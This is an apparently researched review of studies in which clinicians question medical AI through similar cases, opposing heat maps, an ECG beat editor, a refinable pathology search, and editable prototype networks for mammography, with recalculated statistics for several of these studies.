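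Xu and colleagues propose a display for clinicians that adapts to their first diagnosis. A clinician who agrees with the AI would see a short rationale. One who disagrees would also see more detailed evidence, such as similar cases or features that conflict with the diagnosis. The experiment did not test this design, because every participant in the similar-images groups saw the panel for every photograph, whether or not they agreed with the prediction.

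The proposal would show similar images when they are most useful to a clinician, who already has a different diagnosis to compare with the AI's. But with the physicians in this experiment, the full display would have appeared most of the time, because they could have agreed with the AI on a correct diagnosis in at most 11.5% of cases. The AI would also have been right in most of the disagreements. If the physicians' errors and the AI's were independent, only the AI would have been right in about 70% of all cases, and only the physician in about 2%. A panel that always supported the AI would therefore have raised accuracy simply by persuading physicians to accept its diagnosis. To find out whether similar images help clinicians defend a correct diagnosis, a study would need many more photographs that clinicians get right and the AI gets wrong.

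If the software still searched only among cases with the predicted diagnosis, a physician who suspected Lyme disease when the AI predicted eczema would see three examples of eczema and none of Lyme disease. To compare the two diagnoses fairly, she would need to see similar cases of both. A study of vertebral fractures came closer to this by showing cases for each possible diagnosis.

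## Vertebral fractures: showing cases for each possible diagnosis

In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) asked 16 orthopaedists to look for fractures in spinal X-rays. After giving a first answer, the orthopaedists saw similar X-rays, some with a fracture and some without, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The software never gave a diagnosis, so the orthopaedists could only contest their own first answers.

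### Similar cases instead of a verdict

Cabitza and colleagues call this design a pro-hoc explanation, from the Latin for "instead of that", because the cases replace the system's advice. The more common post-hoc explanation follows a piece of advice and explains it. Each X-ray in the study involved three steps:

1. The orthopaedist decided whether the X-ray showed a fracture and rated its difficulty and her own confidence.
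2. The software retrieved three past X-rays with known diagnoses. Two were the most similar ones with the same diagnosis as hers, and one was the most similar with the opposite diagnosis.
3. She gave a final diagnosis and rated her confidence again.

The software ranked the X-rays by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between embeddings. The EEG network used the same measure. In an earlier study by the same group, cosine similarity matched people's ratings of similarity better than the alternatives did, which should make the matches easier for a clinician to judge.

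In the skin study, all the similar images had the diagnosis that the AI predicted. Here, two of the three images always had the diagnosis that the orthopaedist had just given, whether she was right or wrong. Counting the diagnoses would therefore always confirm her first answer, so she had to compare the images themselves to learn anything from the panel.

### Adding effort on purpose

Cabitza and colleagues call this kind of support "frictional" because it deliberately adds effort so that clinicians keep thinking. They suspect that ready-made answers make clinicians dependent on the software and, over the years, erode their skills. They expect more accurate systems to make this worse, and add that some doctors may defer to a system to protect themselves against malpractice claims. A single session with 18 X-rays could not test their suspicion, and they acknowledge that it still needs strong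 empirical support, but they argue for acting on it as a precaution.

There is better evidence that AI advice with explanations can do immediate harm. *AI Transparency Paradox* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues) found in an experiment with 257 medical students that explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. Withholding the advice avoids that harm but also loses the benefit of the advice, which was large in the fetal ultrasound study.

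Cabitza and colleagues list several other frictional designs. A system can offer more than one possible answer or none, present arguments for opposite answers, or wait to respond until the clinician has recorded an opinion. The fracture study combined the last of these with similar cases.

### Sixteen changed diagnoses

Ten participants were spine specialists and six were residents still training in the specialty. All read the same 18 X-rays, which the researchers had chosen for variety and difficulty. The paper reports each group's results mostly as percentages, and the counts below are calculated from those.

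| | Decisions | Right at first | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 180 | 137 (76%) | 10 | 2 | 145 (81%) |
| Residents | 108 | 90 (83%) | 1 | 3 | 88 (81%) |
| All | 288 | 227 (79%) | 11 | 5 | 233 (81%) |

The orthopaedists corrected 11 of their 61 mistakes and changed 5 of their 227 correct answers. Most changes were therefore improvements, but 50 of the original mistakes remained.

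Most of the prevented mistakes were false alarms. Sensitivity rose from 90.3% to 91.0%, and specificity from 67.4% to 70.8%. These percentages imply that half of the X-rays showed a fracture, and that the orthopaedists raised five fewer false alarms but missed only one fewer fracture. Cabitza and colleagues consider a missed fracture much more serious, because the patient may go untreated, whereas a further scan or examination would usually reveal a false alarm.

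The specialists' accuracy rose by about 4 points and the residents' fell by about 2. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the residents did better at first because they took the task more seriously. The residents spent about four minutes longer on it than the specialists and competed informally with one another. They may then have become fixed on their first answers, which would explain why they corrected only one of their 18 mistakes.

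### What a gain of two points can support

No participant saw a plain prediction, so the study cannot show whether similar cases work better or worse than ordinary AI advice. Participants also never looked at the X-rays a second time without the cases. A second look may be enough to change an uncertain orthopaedist's mind, and specialists who had hurried the first time would have benefited most from it.

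The reported p-value of 0.53 comes from a test that treats the first and final diagnoses as unrelated. Comparing the 11 changes for the better with the 5 for the worse gives a p-value of about 0.21, which is still compatible with chance. Among the specialists alone, 10 changes were for the better and 2 for the worse, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. However, that calculation assumes the 12 changes were independent, and one well-matched case could have led several specialists to change their diagnosis of the same X-ray.

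Cabitza and colleagues also estimate how many decisions clinicians would have to make with the similar cases to avoid one mistake. Their overall figure of 50 is reasonable, since clinicians made six fewer mistakes in 288 decisions, or one fewer per 48 decisions. Their figure of six for specialists cannot be right. It would mean 30 fewer mistakes in the specialists' 180 decisions, but specialists made only eight fewer, or about one fewer per 23 decisions. The specialists' figure comes from a formula that uses a standardised effect size rather than a count of mistakes.

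The paper also presents as statistically significant an odds ratio comparing correct decisions with and without the similar cases. The standard formula, applied to the published counts, gives an odds ratio of about 1.14 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.71). The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so this result does not show a benefit either.

Cabitza and colleagues call the study exploratory and acknowledge that it was small. They calculate that detecting an overall effect of this size would take about 6,000 decisions. That would require more than 300 orthopaedists reading 18 X-rays each.

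### Confidence and usefulness

After each decision, participants rated how useful the similar cases had been on a four-point scale. The average was 2.7, slightly above the midpoint of 2.5, and 62% of the ratings were in the upper half. Residents gave significantly higher ratings than specialists (p = 0.010), although only the specialists became more accurate.

When participants' confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell. It sometimes rose even when the diagnosis stayed the same, which Cabitza and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of satisfaction. Whether this is good depends on whether the diagnosis was correct. Participants kept their first answer in 272 decisions, and 50 of those answers were wrong. The paper does not report how confidence changed in those 50, but if it rose, the orthopaedists would have been less likely to order a scan or ask a colleague.

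### How opposing cases can supply an objection

Two of the harder X-rays in the study showed a fracture at the upper front corner of a vertebra. For each, the software found a past X-ray with the same kind of fracture in the same place. An orthopaedist who had first answered "no fracture" could look at that corner again and recognise the break. She would then have a specific reason to change her diagnosis, and a colleague could check that reason by comparing the two images. If the system also gave a diagnosis, she could use the same reason to contest it.

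*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) calls explanations "unilateral" if they support a recommendation without comparing it with the alternatives, as the panels in the skin study do. For example, if an AI recommends a treatment because it addresses three symptoms, a doctor still does not know whether another treatment would address them too. *DoubleTake* (2026), which is about AI models rather than human readers, makes a related criticism of searches that return only the most similar images. It argues that varied evidence matters as much as relevant evidence when the task is to tell diagnoses apart.

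Opposing cases can also show where an AI makes mistakes. In *Let Me Think!*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) displayed the AI's advice on an X-ray beside two similar cases for which the AI had given the same advice, once correctly and once incorrectly. A clinician could object that the new X-ray looked more like the case the AI had got wrong. The display did not significantly improve accuracy, although the more experienced participants valued it highly.

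### How opposing cases can mislead

One X-ray in the fracture study showed a fracture that is hard to see on a plain X-ray, and the most similar past cases had no fracture. Another showed no fracture, but the most similar case had one. Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that the cases shown could have misled an orthopaedist both times. They argue that the second error is less serious because it would lead to an unnecessary scan rather than a missed injury, and they recommend designing such tools to miss as few fractures as possible. That would not help with a rare type of fracture that has few examples in the archive, because the closest fracture case might look nothing like the new one, and the orthopaedist could take the poor match as evidence that there was no fracture.

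**False balance.** Showing cases for both diagnoses can make them seem equally likely when one is much more common. Suppose that 5% of patients with certain symptoms have a fracture, and that the new X-ray resembles the fracture case in a way that is twice as likely if the patient has a fracture. The odds of a fracture are then

(5 / 95) × 2 = 10 / 95

This is a probability of about 10%. An orthopaedist who began by assuming that both diagnoses were equally likely would arrive at 67%. This problem could not appear in the study because half of its X-rays showed a fracture. Showing a probability for each diagnosis, another of the listed frictional designs, would reduce the risk, but it would also bring back the kind of advice that pro-hoc explanations are meant to replace.

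**Added time.** The residents' extra four minutes made them about 15% slower than the specialists. This implies that the specialists took about 27 minutes, or a minute and a half per X-ray, including the ratings. The paper does not report how much of this time the similar cases added. Cabitza and colleagues intend the design to require some extra effort, but they suggest adjusting the amount to how difficult the clinician finds each case. Their results give this some support, since participants rated the similar cases as more useful for X-rays they found difficult, and two-thirds of the specialists' changes concerned such X-rays. However, a tool that showed cases only when clinicians were in doubt would not catch the mistakes they made with confidence.

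### Heat maps for and against a fracture

Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tested a similar idea with heat maps in place of past cases. They call their design "judicial" because the clinician, like a judge, hears both sides before deciding. Sixteen clinicians first diagnosed 18 difficult spine X-rays on their own. For each X-ray, they then saw one heat map supporting a fracture and one supporting no fracture, and could revise their diagnosis. As in the earlier study, the system recommended neither answer.

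Fregosi (2025), in *How to Explain in XAI?*, adds that eight of the participants were spine surgeons and eight were radiologists. She reports that overall accuracy with the heat maps was "not inferior" to accuracy without them, which means that a statistical test ruled out a drop larger than a chosen margin but did not establish an improvement. Accuracy improved significantly among experienced clinicians (p = 0.045), and according to the summary of the original paper, this gain occurred in complex cases. The summary also gives an overall accuracy increase of 0.24 without stating the unit. A gain of 24 percentage points would be hard to reconcile with Fregosi's cautious description.

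Less experienced clinicians did not become significantly more accurate, perhaps because interpreting two opposing explanations was too demanding. In the earlier fracture study, the specialists also gained more than the residents. Both studies were small and came from the same research group, but the pattern is plausible because choosing between two sets of evidence requires knowing what a fracture looks like.

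Fregosi also reports that 57% of participants rated the heat maps as useful, significantly more than half (p = 0.015). The 57% is probably a share of the 288 individual ratings, because nine of 16 participants would not be a significant majority.

A clinician objecting to the software's output can cite a past X-ray's known diagnosis, which remains true even if that X-ray is a poor match for the new one. A heat map has no such independent support. Fregosi explains that the justifications in a judicial system need not be factual, because each is meant to argue persuasively for one diagnosis. A clinician who cites the highlighted region as her reason may therefore be relying on a map that the software would have produced whether or not there was a fracture.

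*Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* (Pe, Bortolotto and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for generating opposing heat maps of vertebral fractures. The maps from a generative method overlapped most with clinicians' own assessments. This suggests clinicians would find those maps easier to interpret, but not that they would make better decisions with them.

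### A planned test of clinicians' sense of agency

Judicial designs are also meant to protect clinicians' sense of agency, their feeling that a decision is their own and that they are responsible for it. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, describe a study to test this. They were still collecting data in 2025 and reported no results.

In their design, medical students and clinicians in Milan diagnose ten written cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For the first five, a simulated AI recommends one diagnosis and explains it. For the other five, participants see two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive justification. The researchers randomly assign participants to see the two diagnoses attributed to either one system or two. Fregosi planned to recruit at least 50 people and to make 80% of the single recommendations correct.

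She hypothesizes that participants will feel more agency and responsibility when they see competing diagnoses, but will be more accurate with a single recommendation. She also expects disagreement between two systems to seem more legitimate because it resembles disagreement between experts, whereas one system that contradicts itself may lose credibility.

Fregosi and colleagues wrote a questionnaire with 22 statements to measure agency. It covers how far the system influenced participants, whether the decisions felt like their own, and whether they felt responsible for them. One statement is about whether they are prepared to defend their decisions to an external reviewer. This is close to justification, but it measures willingness to defend a decision, not the quality of the reasons. A clinician could feel fully responsible for a wrong diagnosis and be ready to defend it with a poor argument.

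Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order of the two blocks is a weakness, because practice in the first could affect the second. Answering the questionnaire after the first block may also make participants think more about their own agency in the second. The planned study includes a single recommendation, which the fracture studies left out, but its recommendations always come with an explanation, and its competing diagnoses come with written arguments instead of past patients.

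## ECG and pathology: letting clinicians question what counts as similar

An orthopaedist in the fracture study who thought a retrieved X-ray was a poor match could only ignore it. Two research groups have built tools that let clinicians change which cases they see. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes a display that lets doctors alter a heartbeat recording and see how the similar cases change. Participants accepted fewer wrong predictions when they saw similar heartbeats than when they saw highlighted features, but being able to alter the recording made no further difference. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes an image search that lets pathologists specify which kinds of similarity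 matter. The pathologists strongly preferred it to an ordinary search, but the study found no difference in diagnostic accuracy.

### Fifty similar heartbeats and an editor

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Suresh and colleagues trained a neural network on 81,123 heartbeats to recognise normal beats and three kinds of abnormal beat. Supraventricular ectopic beats start above the lower chambers but in the wrong place, ventricular ectopic beats start in the lower chambers, and fusion beats combine a normal beat with a ventricular one.

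For each new beat, the software takes an embedding from the network's last hidden layer and finds the 50 closest training beats. It predicts the most common label among them, so the prediction is computed from the cases themselves, as in the oncologist's nearest-neighbour score. A bar chart counts the labels, and a row of 50 dots shows the beats in order of similarity. When the user selects dots, the software overlays those beats on a graph. The lines nearly coincide if the beats are alike, and the graph looks noisy if they differ.

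The editor can amplify, dampen, stretch or compress the whole beat or a selected part of it. The researchers chose these four operations with a cardiologist. After each edit, the software shows the 50 beats closest to the altered version below the original 50.

In one example, the model classifies a narrow beat as supraventricular ectopic. A physician suspects that the model is responding to the narrowness, so she stretches the beat without changing anything else. More of the 50 neighbours are now normal, which supports her suspicion. She could not have tested it with a fixed panel.

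The test is just as useful for objecting to a prediction. A physician who thinks the model gives too much weight to a small bump can flatten the bump and see whether the prediction changes. She can also make several slight edits that should not matter medically. If the prediction changes anyway, she has a reason to distrust it, and a colleague could reproduce the result.

### Agreement with right and wrong predictions

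Suresh and colleagues recruited 11 physicians and three final-year medical students through their own networks and asked them to think aloud during a video call. The comparison display showed the predicted class, its probability and highlighted stretches of the beat. The highlights came from LIME, a common method for estimating which parts of an input mattered to a prediction. Participants used this display and the similar beats in random order, then the similar beats with the editor. Each stage had 12 beats, four of which the model misclassified.

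| Participants' agreement with the model | Highlighted features | Similar beats | Similar beats and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the prediction was right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| When the prediction was wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

Showing similar beats raised agreement with right predictions slightly and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 25 points. This pattern is expected if clinicians use cases as evidence rather than just being persuaded by them. Suresh and colleagues report no significance test, but the published spread between participants gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the 25-point drop if the two sets of answers are treated as coming from separate groups. Each stage had only four wrong predictions, so the result also depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

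The study had no prediction-only condition, so it can't rule out that the highlighting made wrong predictions more convincing. Some of the benefit may also have come from the bar chart, which showed how many neighbours had each label, while the comparison display named a single class.

Someone who declines to agree with a wrong prediction also has not necessarily reached the right diagnosis. Many participants who held back wanted more information about the signal or the patient before deciding. In a hospital, this delay could prevent a mistake or merely take up time.

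The editor did no better than the similar beats alone, even though participants used it last, when they had the most practice. The argument for the editor therefore depends on how participants reasoned with it.

### How participants reasoned about errors

When features were highlighted, seven of the 14 participants first leaned towards the correct class, then persuaded themselves that the model's wrong answer was right. One began to call a beat abnormal, noticed that the model had classified it as normal, and then found features that seemed to justify that classification.

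Seeing similar beats let participants dispute the output. For one beat, most of the neighbours were normal, but a participant noticed that these had a P-wave, a small wave before the main spike, while the new beat and its supraventricular neighbours did not. The participant rejected the majority label and chose "supraventricular ectopic", which was correct. A colleague could check that reason by looking at the same waveforms.

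Other objections were harder to settle. Some participants thought neighbours had the wrong labels. The doctors who labelled the data had also seen the beats before and after each one, so a label could be right even if it seemed wrong for the beat on its own. Participants were also puzzled when neighbours barely resembled the new beat. One likely reason is that only 2.7% of the training beats were supraventricular ectopic, which left the software with few good matches. Participants understood this when the researchers explained it, but had not thought of it themselves. A count of the training beats in each class would have helped them interpret a poor match.

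Ten participants used the editor to test an idea about the model. One of them doubted a prediction of "ventricular ectopic" because the beat looked almost normal. The participant thought the beat was a little narrow and that narrowness was partly what made a beat ventricular, so stretching it should change the prediction to normal. It did, and the participant became more confident in the original prediction. But ventricular beats usually have a broad main spike, as another participant remarked about a different beat. The test showed that the participant could anticipate the model's behaviour, but not that the model's reason was medically sound.

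Some participants could not understand the changes their edits produced, and the medical students often did not know what to test. Suresh and colleagues suggest that software could propose edits that would change the prediction. These suggestions would need a clear explanation. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular professionals, several participants at first misread three what-if scenarios as successive readings over time.

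### Telling a pathology search what matters

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the appearance of the tissue, and the difference between grade 3 and grade 4 can change a patient's treatment. Cai and colleagues built a search tool called SMILY, which finds past tissue images similar to a new one and shows their diagnoses. It does not propose a diagnosis itself. While designing it with three pathologists, they found that the features that matter vary from case to case and even within a single case. One pathologist might be interested in inflammation at one moment and want the search to ignore it at the next. SMILY offers three ways to refine a search:

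- *By region.* The pathologist crops part of the image, such as one gland, and the software searches with the crop alone.
- *By example.* The pathologist marks useful results, and the software searches with the average of their embeddings.
- *By concept.* The pathologist moves a slider to ask for more or less of a feature, such as fused glands.

To make a slider, pathologists label images that do and do not contain the feature. A simple classifier then finds the direction in the embedding space that best separates the two groups, and the slider moves the search along it:

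new query = original query + slider setting × concept direction

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the first rises as glands become more fused. The patient's image is at (0.2, 0.5), a past grade 3 image is at (0.1, 0.5) and a past grade 4 image is at (0.8, 0.5). The grade 3 image is closer, at a distance of 0.1 compared with 0.6. If the concept direction is (1, 0), a slider setting of 0.5 moves the query to (0.7, 0.5). The grade 4 image is now closer, at a distance of 0.1 compared with 0.6. This shows the pathologist which past image the patient's tissue would resemble if its glands were more fused than they are.

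Cai and colleagues first checked that the tools worked as intended. Pathologists rated how strongly a feature appeared in search results on a seven-point scale, without knowing which results came from a refined search. The average rating rose from 2.8 to 5.3 with cropping, from 2.8 to 4.6 with examples and from 2.6 to 5.4 with sliders.

### Twelve pathologists and a conventional search

Twelve pathologists then each assessed six prostate images, three with SMILY and three with a conventional search that only listed the most similar images. The researchers chose images on which pathologists had previously disagreed and randomised the order.

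| Average rating (out of 7) | Conventional search | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Willingness to keep using it in practice | 2.7 | 5.6 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and all 12 pathologists preferred SMILY. They paged through results in the conventional search but usually stayed on the first page in SMILY and refined the results there.

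Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the two interfaces (p = 0.55), and neither did the pathologists' confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.7). Cai and colleagues write in their abstract that pathologists preferred the tools "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy", a stronger claim than the data support. The pathologists assessed only 36 images with each interface. If about 70% of the diagnoses were right, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be roughly 20 percentage points either way, so SMILY could have raised or lowered accuracy considerably without the study detecting it. The right answer was also hard to establish for images that had already divided pathologists. The researchers acknowledge that detecting subtle differences would require a full clinical trial.

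### Telling the algorithm's mistakes from one's own

An unexpected result can mean that the search matched something irrelevant or that the pathologist missed something important. One participant said "Now I'm questioning myself" after repeatedly getting images of prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia, an abnormal growth of cells that can precede cancer.

Participants guessed which feature had misled the search, then used the refinement tools to crop it out and search again. Suppose a pathologist suspects that a large benign gland is attracting irrelevant matches. If the matches disappear when she crops out the gland, the search was probably responding to it. She can then object that the search matched the wrong gland and show a colleague both sets of results. If the matches remain, she has reason to look again at the rest of the tissue. Cropping does not show which diagnosis is right, however,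 and it may remove tissue that matters.

### Searching until the cases agree

The same tools make it easy to collect support for a mistaken diagnosis. Some participants felt reassured when each refinement brought up more images in the category they already favoured. Cai and colleagues warn that this could lead to confirmation bias.

Searching by example can mislead a pathologist, because once she has marked some results, the software searches with those images instead of the patient's. If she marks two grade 4 images and gets back a page of grade 4 images, she has learned only that they resemble the two she chose. The page is not independent evidence that the patient has grade 4 cancer.

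Trying many refinements also increases the chance of finding support for a wrong grade. Suppose the patient has grade 3 cancer, but each refinement has a 30% chance of producing a page that seems to favour grade 4. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one such page in four refinements would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Real refinements build on one another, so the figure is only illustrative, but a pathologist who stops at the first page that supports their view will be misled more often than one who looks at all four. One participant worried about "injecting too much of my interpretation" through the sliders.

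Cai and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. They propose that the software point out refinements the user has not tried and alert her when one strengthens a diagnosis she was not considering. A clinician can also search for cases that count against the output. *From black-box prediction to transparent insight*, a review of AI research on liver cancer, gives the example of a physician who responds to a high-risk prediction by asking for patients with similar features who did well. The review presents this as a possibility, since current explanation systems mostly give information in one direction.

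### Newer studies and tools

Radiologists in recent studies have had some control over searches, though usually less than SMILY offers. Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, asked 36 radiologists to diagnose eight MRI scans each, four with a similar-case search and four without. They could use Google and medical reference sites in both conditions. Accuracy was 73.6% with the search and 63.2% without it (p = 0.049). This is better evidence of a benefit than the SMILY study provides, but the radiologists controlled the matching mainly by choosing which slice of the scan to search with. Accuracy also fell with the search for nine of the 48 patients, including three for whom it fell from two correct readers out of three to none.

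Clinicians may not use an option to refine a search. Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, tested software that lets readers select, combine or exclude regions of a lung scan. Nobody searched the same scan more than once, although the software allowed it. Two trainee radiologists each read 14 scans without the software and again six weeks later with it. Together they made 10 correct diagnoses out of 28 the first time and 13 the second, and one trainee accounted for all of the improvement. The abstract gives a larger increase, from 35.7% to 53.6%, but the two percentages come from different groups of patients.

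Cases can also have a large effect when users have no control over them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment*, gave four pathologists a fixed set of five similar slides for each slide they assessed. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 81% in grading liver cancer and from 85% to 91% in detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. On the second task, one pathologist got one fewer slide right out of 25 but became more confident. The pathologists always worked without the similar slides first, though a month separated the two rounds. None of these three studies compared a fixed set with one that clinicians could refine, so they cannot show whether refinement itself improves decisions.

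Developers have continued to add controls. *The Dynamics of Explainability* (Pawar, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that calculates how much each feature contributed to a prediction of heart disease and lets users choose which patients to use as the comparison. Users can, for example, restrict the comparison to patients with the opposite prediction, or hold age and sex constant. The researchers demonstrated the dashboard on 297 existing patient records but had not yet tested it with clinicians. *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026) describes a search engine that lets pathologists choose the region to search with and inspect the patches of tissue that produced each match. *MED-COPILOT* (2026) describes a medical assistant that lets users choose whether to base its answer on a similar patient's record, clinical guidelines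 or both. A clinician could ask the same question with and without the similar patient to see whether that patient changed the answer.

### A changed search and an unchanged model

Refining a search in SMILY changes the query but not the neural network. If the network gives too much weight to benign glands, the next pathologist who searches with a similar image will get the same irrelevant results and have to crop out the gland too. The ECG editor has the same limit, because it changes only the copy of the heartbeat that the model receives.

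This is enough for a clinician who needs to decide about one patient. Cai and colleagues also see it as an advantage, because pathologists can adapt the search to each case without waiting for developers to collect new labels and retrain the network. A feature that is irrelevant for one patient may be decisive for another, so not every refinement should become permanent. But when many pathologists keep removing the same feature, they have probably found a fault in the network, and their corrections will help other patients only if someone collects and acts on them.

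## Mammography and other imaging: correcting a model through its prototypes

When pathologists refined a search in SMILY, the neural network behind it stayed the same, but a prototype network can be changed more directly. It classifies an image by adding up the image's similarities to a set of prototypes, so someone who objects to a prototype can remove it from the sum. In one test on photographs of skin lesions, researchers removed 9 of a model's 21 prototypes, and its accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. When they forced out a tenth prototype, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The researchers were not skin specialists, and practising clinicians have so far had little part in such corrections.

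### A radiologist's view of the prototypes

A clinician can object to a prototype only if they can tell a good one from a bad one. In *Applying ProtoPNet to Breast Masses Classification*, Carloni, Berti and colleagues (2022) trained ProtoPNet, the network that Nicolson and colleagues adapted for fetal ultrasound, to tell benign breast masses from malignant ones. They used cropped images from a public collection of mammograms, 1,056 for training and 262 for testing, half of them benign. The trained model had 11 benign prototypes and 18 malignant ones, and it classified 68.5% of the test images correctly. It detected about 77% of the malignant masses but misclassified about 40% of the benign ones.

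A radiologist with 16 years' experience then rated the model's prototypes on a five-point scale. She found about 88% of the malignant prototypes acceptable but only 50% of the benign ones. She also compared 30 test images with their best-matching prototypes and judged the matched patches clinically similar in 20 cases. Finally, she rated whole explanations, each made up of the two strongest matches, and found them convincing for 89% of the masses the model classified as malignant and 50% of those it classified as benign.

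*Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025), a thesis that includes this study, suggests a reason for the difference. A suspicious edge justifies recalling a patient even if it appears in only one view of the breast. To call a mass benign, a radiologist has to look for typical benign signs in both views, and a single patch cannot show both. The thesis concludes that the explanations align with a radiologist's viewpoint, which is generous given how the study's radiologist judged the benign prototypes. She was also the only rater, and she made no diagnoses with the model's help.

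### Measuring prototypes against annotated mammograms

Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, replaced the radiologist's opinion with automatic measurements. They trained three kinds of prototype network, including ProtoPNet, on whole mammograms from the same collection, in which experts had marked and described each mass and calcification (a deposit of calcium). For each prototype, they found the ten training images that matched it most strongly and compared the matching patches with the experts' marks. Their framework has seven measures. One counts the prototypes, and the other six assess how well they fit medical knowledge:

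- *Relevance* is the share of prototypes for which at least one of the ten patches contains the centre of a marked abnormality. It ranged from 28% to 36% across the three networks.
- *Specialization* is the share of the ten patches that show the same kind of abnormality, averaged over the relevant prototypes. When the only kinds were mass and calcification, the best network reached 37%.
- *Uniqueness* is the number of different abnormalities that the relevant prototypes represent, divided by the number of those prototypes. It ranged from 13% to 53%.
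- *Coverage* is the share of the 132 types of abnormality in the collection that have a prototype. The best network covered 25%.
- *Class-specificity* is the share of relevant prototypes that count most towards the class their abnormality usually belongs to. It ranged from 52% to 65%.
- *Localization* is the overlap between the matching patch and the marked abnormality, divided by the total area they cover. For the strongest match, it was between 4% and 7%.

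The localization figures are low partly because the researchers used a small patch of fixed size, which covers little of a large mass even when it lies entirely inside it. The relevance figures are harder to explain this way, because one good patch in ten was enough to pass. Many of the other prototypes showed normal tissue, the chest muscle or the black background. The radiologist in the earlier study saw fewer such prototypes, probably because the model in that study was trained on images already cropped to the mass.

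Even so, the networks classified mammograms nearly as well as ordinary neural networks did, so good performance does not show that a model's prototypes make medical sense. Pathak and colleagues also found duplicates, such as several prototypes of the same muscle. A radiologist who removed one would change little, because the others would still respond to the muscle.

*MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports that PIP-Net, another of the three networks in the mammography comparison, failed to learn usable predictors for most findings on chest X-rays in the configuration tested. For those findings, a clinician would have no meaningful prototypes to correct.

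### When the highlighted patch is not the reason

Each cell in ProtoPNet's grid of matches can depend on a much larger area of the image than the patch shown on the screen, because successive layers of the network combine information from neighbouring regions. A marker outside the box around a breast mass may therefore contribute to the box's score.

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) starts from the principle that the area outside the highlighted region should not affect the result. If a prototype scores 3.0 on the whole image but 1.2 when everything outside that region is masked, most of the score depended on something the user was not shown. The paper proposes training the network on whole and masked versions of each image and penalizing it when their similarity scores differ.

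Similarity scores can also change for reasons no clinician would notice. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review, notes that image noise and JPEG compression can corrupt the scores.

These faults matter for contesting the output because people judge a prototype by its picture. A radiologist might remove a useful prototype because its box lies beside the tumour, or keep a bad one because its box lies on the tumour, even though its score comes from elsewhere in the image. She would need the result of a masking test to be confident in either decision.

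### Training with radiologists' annotations

One way to prevent bad prototypes is to tell the network during training which parts of an image matter. *IAIA-BL* (2021) describes a mammography model, based on ProtoPNet, that was built this way. According to GEN's *Breast Cancer AI Could Help Train Students, Improve High-Stakes Decision Making*, the developers hired radiologists to label the images, focusing on the edges of each lesion. Fuzzy edges or lines radiating outwards suggest cancer.

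As Carloni explains, the radiologists' annotations enter the model in two ways. Experts outline the medically relevant region of a training image, and the training process penalizes prototypes that match anything outside it. In outline,

training loss = usual loss + λ × similarity to prototypes outside the outlined region

The number λ sets how heavily such matches count. A prototype that responds to a label in the corner of the image raises the loss, so training pushes it towards the lesion. Experts also record the type of edge, such as spiculated (with radiating lines) or circumscribed (sharply defined). The model first uses its prototypes to score these types and then calculates the risk of cancer from the scores. A radiologist can therefore dispute how the model classified the edge, for example by saying that it is not spiculated, separately from how the model calculated the risk from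 the edge type.

The model reached an area under the curve of 0.84, meaning it would score a randomly chosen malignant mass higher than a randomly chosen benign one 84% of the time. Carloni and colleagues' model reached 0.72 without such annotations, but on different images, so the difference does not measure how much the annotations contributed.

The radiologists who labelled the images influenced the whole model, but only before it had made any predictions for a clinician to contest. Someone who finds a fault later would have to ask the developers for new annotations and retraining.

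### Switching off a prototype

*PIP-Net* (2023) presents a network that works like a short scoring sheet. The network is trained to match each image patch to a single prototype. Most prototypes have no weight in the final score, and the rest can only add evidence for a class. A user can switch off a prototype by setting its weight to zero, without retraining the network.

*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023) was a demonstration by researchers that applied the network to fractures and skin cancer and explored how people could adjust its reasoning in this way. *Developing Interactive Systems for Enhanced …* (2025), a conference abstract, stated that nobody had yet built an interface linking models like PIP-Net to clinical work, and described one for hip fractures.

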